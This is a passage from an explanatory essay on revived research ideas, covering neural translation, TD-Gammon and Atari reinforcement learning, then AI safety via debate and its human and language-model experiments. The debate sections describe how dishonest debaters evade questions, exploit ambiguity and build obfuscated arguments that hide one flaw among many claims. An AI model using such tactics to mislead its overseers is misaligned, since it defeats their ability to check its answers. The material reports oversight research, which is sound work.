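No one seems to have published a verdict that neural translation did not work. Statistical translation, which learns from translated texts how likely one phrase is to translate another, became the standard method because it ran on the computers of the 1990s, although it needed large amounts of text. Castaño kept publishing on neural translators until at least 2005. Others put small neural networks inside statistical systems. Khalilov, Fonollosa and colleagues, for example, used one to score how natural the output was on an Italian-English task of about 150,000 words.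 In *Traducción automática neuronal*, Casacuberta Nolla and Peris Abril (2017) called the 1997 approach initially very promising and credited its eventual success to new network designs, new components and new processors. Casacuberta was involved in the early work, so this is decent evidence that the line lapsed because it needed too much computation and not because an experiment had gone badly. The case therefore fits the definition of a premature negative verdict poorly, although the practical effect was much the same.

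### The return of neural translation

Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013), in *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models*, combined a convolutional network that processed the source sentence with a recurrent network that generated the translation. The model's perplexity on human translations was more than 43 per cent lower than that of alignment-based statistical models, which means it gave those translations much higher probability. They used it to re-rank lists of candidate translations, not yet to replace a statistical system, and matched one of the best systems of the time.

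A year later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google produced whole translations with neural networks alone. For *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), they trained an encoder-decoder on 12 million English-French sentence pairs, with vocabularies of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. It had 384 million weights, and training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. Its recurrent units were long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have gates that control what each unit keeps and discards. This reduces how much the error signal shrinks over long sequences. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published LSTM in 1997, the same year as the Spanish networks.

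Sutskever and colleagues also fed in each source sentence backwards. This put its first words close to the first words of the translation, so training could start from some short-range connections between related words.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, attacked a different weakness. An encoder-decoder has to squeeze a sentence of any length into one state of fixed size. They kept the encoder's state at every source word instead, and let the decoder consult all of them, a technique they called attention. To produce the i-th word of the translation, the network does the following:

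1. For each source position j, a small network compares the decoder's current state with the encoder's state hⱼ and gives a score eᵢⱼ.
2. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. The decoder receives the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ and uses it to choose the word.

Every step is differentiable, so back-propagation trains the scoring network together with the rest of the model. Attention was a practical answer to the alignment problem of 1997.

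Both groups used the same test set and very similar training text, which for Google included about 348 million French words. The usual measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words the output shares with a human translation.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues, no attention | 17.82 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, attention | 26.75 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, attention, longer training | 28.45 |
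| Sutskever and colleagues, one network, normal word order | 26.17 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, one network, reversed source | 30.59 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, five networks combined, reversed source | 34.81 |
| Standard statistical system | 33.30 |
| Best system in the 2014 competition | 37.0 |

The first two rows most clearly isolate the effect of a new technique, attention. Bahdanau and colleagues trained both networks on the same data, with the same procedure, for about five days each. Attention added nine points, and the gain was greatest on long sentences. The networks' vocabulary of 30,000 words held their scores down. On sentences without unknown words, the longest-trained network scored 36.15 and the statistical system 35.63.

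Yet Sutskever and colleagues did better without attention. Their single network with normal word order beat the attention-free network in the first row by about eight points, nearly as much as attention had added. Most of that gain probably came from the network's size, but its larger vocabulary, four layers and different recurrent unit may also have helped. Reversing the source added more than four points with no extra computation. Combining five networks took five times the computation and added about four more points, which they needed to beat the statistical system.

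The Google network had roughly 4,800 times as many weights as the largest network of 1997 and was trained on 4,000 times as many sentence pairs. By a rough count, training it once took two billion billion arithmetic operations. A good workstation of 1997, at perhaps a hundred million operations a second, would have needed around seven hundred years.

Scale was therefore necessary, but the first win over a statistical baseline did not require attention. Nobody measured whether the simple recurrent units of 1997 would have been good enough at the new scale. Sutskever and colleagues could not train a network of such units with the source sentences in normal order. They believed that reversing the sentences would make training easy, but did not test this. In *Making sense of neural machine translation*, Forcada (2017) described the modern encoder-decoder as "coincidentally similar" to the one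 he and Ñeco had proposed. The basic layout is similar, but the 1997 design had neither gated units nor attention.

Within two years neural systems were beating statistical ones on many pairs of languages, and Google and the translation company Systran had announced their own. According to *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), work on translation also produced the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's large language models.

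### TD-Gammon and the games that did not follow

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM reported that a small neural network had taught itself backgammon. Its inputs encoded how many pieces each player had on each point of the board, and its output estimated how the game would end. To choose a move, the program applied the network to the position each legal move would lead to and picked the move with the best estimated outcome.

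Training used a rule called temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name TD-Gammon. The network played both sides. After each move, the program compared the estimate V for the new position with the estimate for the previous one and changed each weight by

η × (V(new) − V(previous)) × the slope of V(previous) with respect to that weight

If the estimate rose from 0.55 to 0.62, the rule pushed the earlier estimate up towards 0.62. The full version also adjusted the estimates for positions further back, by smaller amounts. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced V(new). That result was the only information from outside the network, and over many games its effect spread back to the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

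Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program beat Sun's Gammontool and played about as well as a network he had trained on expert knowledge. He later added hand-made inputs, such as the probability that the opponent will hit an exposed piece, and the program reached the level of the world's best players. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit the program's strength entirely to reinforcement learning and self-play, which describes the 1992 version better than the later one.

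Early attempts to apply the method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers came to believe that it worked only in backgammon. Chess and Go have no dice, whereas backgammon's dice force a program that plays itself into positions it would otherwise never visit.

Pollack and Blair made the main argument for this view in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996). They trained a network of 3,980 weights, almost the same as one of Tesauro's, without back-propagation or temporal-difference learning. Their program added random noise to the weights, played the altered network against the original and, if the altered network won enough games, moved the original weights 5 per cent of the way towards the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds the network won about 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a strong public program, and their best players won about 45 per cent. They judged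 this to be roughly Tesauro's 1992 level and concluded that his learning rule had not been essential.

They attributed the result to backgammon itself. A chess program that learns by playing itself can start repeating the same kinds of game, or drawing endlessly, and stop improving. Backgammon has no draws, and a lucky roll can change who is likely to win until late in the game. They did not think dice alone were enough, because other researchers had added randomness to deterministic games with little success.

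Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, answered a later version of this argument by running his 1992 networks against Pubeval. Their results improved with size, with networks of 10, 20 and 40 hidden units winning 50.7, 55.7 and 60.2 per cent of games. He estimated that the gap between the 20-unit network and the co-evolved one was worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the co-evolution experiment, he got no higher than 41 per cent and found that the weights stayed so small that the hidden units added almost nothing to what a single-layer network could do.

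Tesauro's results showed that the learning rule mattered, but backgammon could still have been unusually easy to learn by self-play, as the failures at other games suggested. Theoretical work discouraged researchers further by showing that combining this family of methods with neural networks could make the estimates diverge, or grow without settling. According to Mnih and colleagues, most work in reinforcement learning then turned to linear functions, which came with better guarantees.

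### The Atari network

Mnih and colleagues, at the London company DeepMind, started from TD-Gammon and asked whether two decades of hardware improvements, along with modern networks, could take the approach further. They tested it on seven Atari 2600 video games. The network received only the screen, the score and the signal that a game had ended. Its design and settings were the same for every game, except for one adjustment in a game where lasers blinked out of view.

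It learned by Q-learning, a method from around the time of TD-Gammon. For each possible action a in situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. After an action that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and γ is the discount. Two further ingredients mattered:

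- **Convolutional layers** worked on the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 points. Earlier programs had used features that people designed for Atari games.
- **Experience replay** stored the most recent million frames of play and trained on random samples of 32. Successive screens are nearly identical, so learning from them in order gives the network a long run of almost the same example. The technique dates from Long-Ji Lin's work in 1993.

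After 10 million frames per game the average scores were:

| Game | Best earlier linear method | Mnih and colleagues | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The network beat the linear methods in every game and the human player in three. It did worst in games that require planning over long stretches. An evolutionary method that used hand-made object detection had a higher best score on Space Invaders, so the paper reports a record in only six games.

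This disproves the simplest form of the belief, since the approach worked outside backgammon. The estimates did not diverge in any run, although no theorem ruled it out. But the Atari games have one player, so the experiment did not test Pollack and Blair's worry about programs that play themselves at deterministic games. The learner also added randomness, as dice do in backgammon, by choosing every action at random at first and one in ten later. When DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by self-play in 2017, it trained on the results of a search through possible continuations and used thousands of specialised chips, so it differed in method as well as scale.

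The Atari network had about 680,000 weights, compared with about 4,000 for a backgammon network with 20 hidden units, and needed roughly 700 times as many multiplications per input. At the speed assumed above for a 1997 workstation, training it to play one game would have taken between several months and a few years. That was too slow for research that needs many trial runs, but much more feasible than neural translation. Almost all the techniques had been published by 1993, and the main novelty was combining them at this scale.

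The 2013 paper gives no scores for a network without replay, so it does not separate the effect of the technique from that of more computation. The group's longer 2015 paper in *Nature* made that comparison, and scores fell steeply without replay. A faster computer alone would probably not have made TD-Gammon's method, which learned from each move once and in order, work on these games.

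## Debate with human debaters

Neural translation and game playing needed faster computers. Debate, a method from AI safety, needed AI systems that could hold a conversation, and these did not exist yet, so researchers tested it with people. Most of those experiments went badly until one in 2023 went well, and it is still unclear why.

### The 2018 proposal

Reinforcement learning often relies on rewards from human raters, which works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If raters cannot check a long proof, they give a convincing but flawed one the same reward as a correct one. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise systems more capable than themselves.

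Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making the systems check each other in a game:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

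The debaters are normally copies of one system, which improves by playing against itself, much as TD-Gammon did. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, without listing every argument for every destination. If both debate well, that line should contain the strongest objections on each side.

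The debate method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, lying loses on average and self-play should push the debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

They also offered an analogy from the theory of computation, in which a computer program with limited time replaces the human judge. The time limit grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can solve within that limit. If one debater gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory,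 however long it runs. Researchers believe this class is far larger than the other two.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a number of a hundred digits, this takes about 330 halvings. The judge does almost no work, but Bob needs to know which half contains the error, which may be as hard as answering the original question. The proof avoids this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

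### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, the handwritten digit dataset on which Cireşan's group had set a record in 2010. They trained a small network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six or four of its bright pixels, chosen at random. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

The experimenters then let two players see the whole image. The honest player named the correct digit, the other player named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The player whose digit got the higher score from the judge won. The experimenters played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a success only if the honest player won them all.

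| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names a digit in advance | Honest player wins, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Much of the honest player's advantage came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance, because a liar who can change the claim depending on which pixels come up is much harder to catch. When the liar had to commit, many of the successful lies passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to a dark spot that would be bright in an 8.

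The result fits the central claim, but apart from the opening label, the players could not say anything false, because they could only reveal the image's actual pixels. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself.

Later that year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, called the experiments promising but raised two questions that tests with pixels could not settle. They asked whether the central claim holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were much better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

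### People in place of models

Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language but noted that "unrestricted dialog models remain far from human performance". In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that open questions about human reasoning and bias needed experiments on people. In a passage quoted by Packt Hub, they called machine learning "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks" and proposed replacing the AI debaters with humans. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* explains that lessons from human debates could later be applied to machines.

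This left the problem of how to imitate a debater who is cleverer than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater intelligence. On a website they had built, two people could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a third person who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. The researchers reported that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, but the games were informal and they published no counts.

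### The OpenAI experiments of 2019 and 2020

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tried harder questions in the second half of 2019. The team used puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems with counterintuitive answers. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water.) One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, before a judge without expertise in physics. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

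Researchers first showed debate transcripts to paid online workers, who rushed through them. The researchers then used clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters, but debate was still unreliable. The dishonest debater could often avoid a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

The team did not conclude from this that debate fails. They ran debates among themselves, looked for the dishonest strategy that was winning, changed the rules to stop it, and started again. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, lists the problems and the rules the team had arrived at.

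| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evades questions | Each side states separate claims, the other side objects to some, and the next round concerns one disputed claim only |
| Each claim is true but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A statement has several meanings, and the debater picks whichever is convenient | A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate |
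| A debater steers the debate back to the same question for ever | Choosing what to discuss next costs some of the debater's score |
| Slightly overconfident claims usually win | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities, not on who wins |
| Judges are careless | A short test of attention and critical reasoning selects them |

Ambiguity was an especially persistent problem. In the ice problem, the dishonest debater could argue that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater switched to the meaning that made that step true.

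Questioning an earlier copy of a dishonest debater stops the debater from changing the meaning of a claim to escape a challenge, because the copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack. The copy must either keep to one meaning, which exposes the flaw, or contradict itself, which the honest debater can show to the judge. Human debaters have no such copies, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several practical examples and proved that it extends the range of questions a debate can settle in the idealised theory.

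### Obfuscated arguments

One problem remained after every change to the rules. Barnes came across it while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, and she could not find the mistake in that argument.

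Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, a long false argument with very few flaws, which neither debater can find. Both know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and any step the judge checks is almost certainly sound.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Computers can easily show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors.

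- The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies the number as not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.
- The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all.

At least one of the dishonest claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If they could always tell where to object, they could find the factors by repeated halving. Otherwise they have to guess, and each guess may lead the debate into a range that contains no factor. After thirty random choices, the chance of still being in the range with the flaw is about one in a billion. The judge then examines a narrow claim that is true, so the dishonest debater wins.

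The judge cannot simply distrust a long argument whenever the opponent suspects a hidden error. A dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake nobody can find, and the two debates would look alike to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano conceded that this example is easier to deal with than realistic ones. A judge might accept that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than finding factors, so that failing to find an error means more in one case than in the other. But they also gave a general recipe for building such arguments. Suppose someone wants to defend a false statement F. They choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claim:

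1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 is wrong, claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false, but neither debater knows which. If the opponent attacks claim 1, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement B and supports A with two new claims, "if B is true, A is true" and "if that implication holds, A is true". Again, if A is false, exactly one of the two is wrong. Repeating this for ten levels gives 1,024 claims with one error among them.

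The recipe also seemed to work outside logic. Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had studied. The evidence is rather thin, though. When a reader asked under the post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was "Not systematically". A physicist from outside the team might have found some.

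If the problem is general, debate is much less powerful than in the 2018 theory. Barnes and Christiano wrote that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with their own resources. Debate could still be useful, because verifying those conclusions may take arguments too long for an unaided person to check. But experts can also have good reason to be confident in conclusions that can't be verified this way. They often rely on patterns learned from many examples, which may have no short justification that a layperson could follow.

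Barnes and Christiano did not recommend giving up on debate. They saw two ways to supervise systems whose decisions rest on such knowledge. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, and the other was to find reasons to trust what models learn from data. They thought the second, at least, was "better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments". Their negative result is much stronger evidence than a few failed trials would have been, because they spent more than a year changing the rules and found a theoretical weakness that they could describe precisely. However, the result concerns what debate can guarantee, not whether it helps on ordinary questions.

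### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a theoretical reply. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, as before. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

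Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among a hundred and doesn't know where it is. The estimator can give every claim a probability of 99 per cent. To win, the prover must pick a claim for which this estimate is noticeably wrong, which it can't do without knowing which claim is false. The obfuscation that defeated the honest debater in the old game now defeats the prover too. The proof depends on computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible computation can tell the false claim from the true ones, so the estimator loses almost nothing by giving them all the same probability. The estimates also allow for an error, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion just because nobody found the flaw.

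The guarantee assumes that, roughly, the right answer has a supporting argument whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. This rules out long arguments that a single flawed step can overturn. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for arguments robust enough to survive a few flaws, so the new game may help least with the arguments that worried them most. The guarantee also concerns idealised debaters, and nobody knows how many of the questions people would want to ask an AI system have stable arguments.

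### Two null results on reading comprehension

A group based mainly at New York University compared judges who read arguments with judges who did not. They used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw both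 the excerpts and the arguments with the story.

Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, judges were right 62.5 to 70.2 per cent of the time with the story alone and 72.3 to 74.0 per cent with the excerpts as well. Adding the arguments lowered this slightly, to between 67.7 and 71.7 per cent. In a survey, almost a quarter of the judges who replied said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

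Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had not helped because the writers never answered each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired new writers to rebut each of the earlier arguments. The judges were the half of 32 freelancers who did best in a trial round. They had up to five minutes per judgment, could look at the story throughout, and could decline to answer.

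| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Story and excerpts, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, judges gave fewer wrong answers in both conditions, but the arguments still made no difference. Poor writing does not easily explain the failure, since team members rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that about nine in ten rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. The team also noted that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were matters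 of interpretation with reasonable arguments for both answers. Even perfect debaters might not help much on such questions.

In the one-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues wrote that their study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up". The abstract of the two-turn paper states much more broadly that "in the case of answering reading comprehension questions, debate is not a helpful format", though the paper's conclusion leaves open that debate could help elsewhere, for example on highly technical tasks. The second study added one more turn, and judges could still consult the story. That evidence supports a conclusion about short written arguments shown to judges who can consult the story, but not one about reading comprehension in general.

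### A positive result with student debaters

A year later another team at New York University, including some of the same people, got a different result. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also used stories and questions from QuALITY, but the judges could not read the story at all. In this hidden-passage setting, they learned about it only from what the debaters said and from the excerpts they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

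Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debating team, six were researchers on the project and one was a master's student. They took turns as debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation. The judge could reply with questions, state the probability of each answer, and then end the debate or ask for another round. The judge's final score was

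log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0, and one who immediately declares the question an even bet scores −1.

The team invented consultancy as a baseline. The judge talks to a single expert who has read the story and argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for training on human ratings, in which a rater faces one persuasive system with nobody to contradict it.

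They also replaced the people who argued with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. People remained the judges in all four conditions.

| | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

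With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points (p = 0.04), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance 4 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The debates were also shorter, and on average showed the judge only 3.5 per cent of the story. Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better than they would have by giving even odds at the start.

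Consultancy did badly because people are good at misleading a judge when nobody contradicts them. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common cause of mistakes, at 46 per cent, was that the honest debater had not used the story well. Better honest debaters should make fewer such mistakes, although better dishonest debaters would partly cancel the gain.

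The team acknowledged most of the weaknesses in this evidence. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and some participants joined or left in between. Several sessions could be about the same story. When the team reanalysed the results to allow for differences between judges, the advantage of human debate barely remained significant (p = 0.0487). The difference could easily be much smaller in a replication, because the result is so close to the usual threshold.

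Debate showed no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the humans did, repeated itself, and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It also lied poorly. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent), which made consultancy look safer than it would with a better liar. Michael and colleagues wrote that current models might lack the skill to deceive or to argue, or that they had perhaps not worked hard enough on the prompt themselves. They did not conclude that debate fails with language models, and other groups soon tested it with stronger ones.

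### What changed between the experiments

The 2022 experiments differ from the later ones in too many ways to conclude that debate only needed stronger debaters and a better format.

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | Hired writers | Hired writers rebutting earlier arguments | Mostly competitive student debaters |
| Exchange | None | One rebuttal, usually by a new writer | Opponents answer each other |
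| Length | One turn | Two turns | Until the judge stops it |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quote |
| Time to read the arguments | The same 90 seconds | The same five minutes | No limit |
| Judge can question debaters | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | 194 online workers | The better half of 32 freelancers | The participants themselves, with feedback sessions |
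| Judge's answer | One of two options | An option with a confidence level, or none | A probability, with a cost for each extra round |
| Questions | Difficult, with a tempting wrong answer | The same | Restricted to those needing more than a sentence or two of context |
| Baseline | The story, with or without excerpts | The story and excerpts | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suggested that the results differed because their debates were longer, judges could ask questions and the story was hidden from them. They wrote that the earlier judges had 90 seconds with the text, which is true of the one-turn study but not of the two-turn one. Hiding the story is a plausible explanation, because judges who can search the text themselves may have little use for arguments about it. But the team did not vary any of these features separately.

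Adding a second turn alone did not help in 2022. Nor did giving judges longer to look at the story, since results in the one-turn study's pilot hardly changed between 60 and 120 seconds. The GPT-4 sessions kept the hidden story, the open-ended length and the judge's questions, but debate still had no advantage, so those features were not enough without capable debaters. Capable debaters might not have been enough in the 2022 format either, because a judge who is busy searching the story might find a champion student debater no more useful than a hired writer.

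The most awkward difference between the studies is the baseline. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts are better than one expert who may be lying. The two null results and the positive result could therefore all be correct. The 2023 result does count against the claim that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, at least where the alternative is a single unreliable adviser. It does not contradict the narrower finding that short written arguments did not help judges who could consult the text.

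The 2023 experiment had no condition in which judges saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments, so it can't be compared directly with the one-turn study, where the excerpts provided all of the improvement. It is therefore unclear how much of the judges' 84 per cent success came from the arguing and how much from having two people with opposite interests choose what to quote.

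## Debate between language models since 2023

Michael and colleagues found no gain from debate when GPT-4 did the arguing, and left open whether the model or their prompt was at fault. Other groups have since tried debate with stronger models, better-chosen arguments, special training and different questions. Some found large gains and others found none.

### Training the debaters and the judge together

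Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes an experiment from the same period at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier attempts there, the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so the new experiment had no back-and-forth between debaters. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote a single argument for one of two answers to a question from QuALITY, the collection used in the earlier human experiments, without seeing the other's argument. The judge, also a language model, saw only the debaters' arguments and marked quotations, as in Michael's experiment.

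The team trained the debater by reinforcement learning against itself. The reward for each argument increased with the judge's preference for the answer it supported, so the debater learned to convince this judge. At the same time, the team trained the judge to predict the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67 per cent, even after training on the same questions.

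The debaters got better at winning, but this did not make the judge clearly more accurate. The accuracy figures average over the same debaters for each version of the judge, so the rise in accuracy came from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of an effect from stronger debaters more likely reflected the limits of 2023 models than a flaw in debate.

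### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find such an effect, and they found it without training the debaters at all. They kept the hidden story and the marked quotations, and used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, for their main results. Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at once and neither could use more than 150 words. To make the debaters more persuasive, the team used best-of-N selection:

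1. The debater writes N different arguments for its assigned answer.
2. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot read the story, estimates how convincing a judge would find each one.
3. The highest-scoring argument goes into the debate, and the program discards the rest.

The main results used N = 16. The selection never uses the correct answer, so it could also run on questions that nobody has answered yet.

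| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

The human judges were 21 paid workers whom the team chose from 30 after a training phase. Their final test covered only 47 questions, so the figures might shift somewhat with a different set. But the difference between debate and consultancy was much larger than chance would explain (p = 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript), and model judges also did better with debate on a set of 400 questions.

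Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or of rewriting in response to critiques. They rated the debaters with Elo, the system used in chess. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were strong. With consultants, judges were less accurate when the consultants were stronger, because selection helped those defending a wrong answer more than those defending the right one.

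Khan and colleagues found that selection made consultants better at misleading, while the same pressure on debaters favoured the truth. This difference matters because language models are often poor liars, which makes any form of supervision look safer than it would be with a determined deceiver. Debaters, for example, often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The team still warns that its models had been through training that inclines them to honesty, and that debate might not suit models that deceive on purpose.

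Long debates and questions from the judge, which Michael and colleagues had thought important, did not help here. Human judges who questioned the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

Quotations mattered much more. When the debaters could argue but not quote, model judges became less accurate, since a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Model judges, at least, did better when the debaters could quote but not argue than when they could do both.

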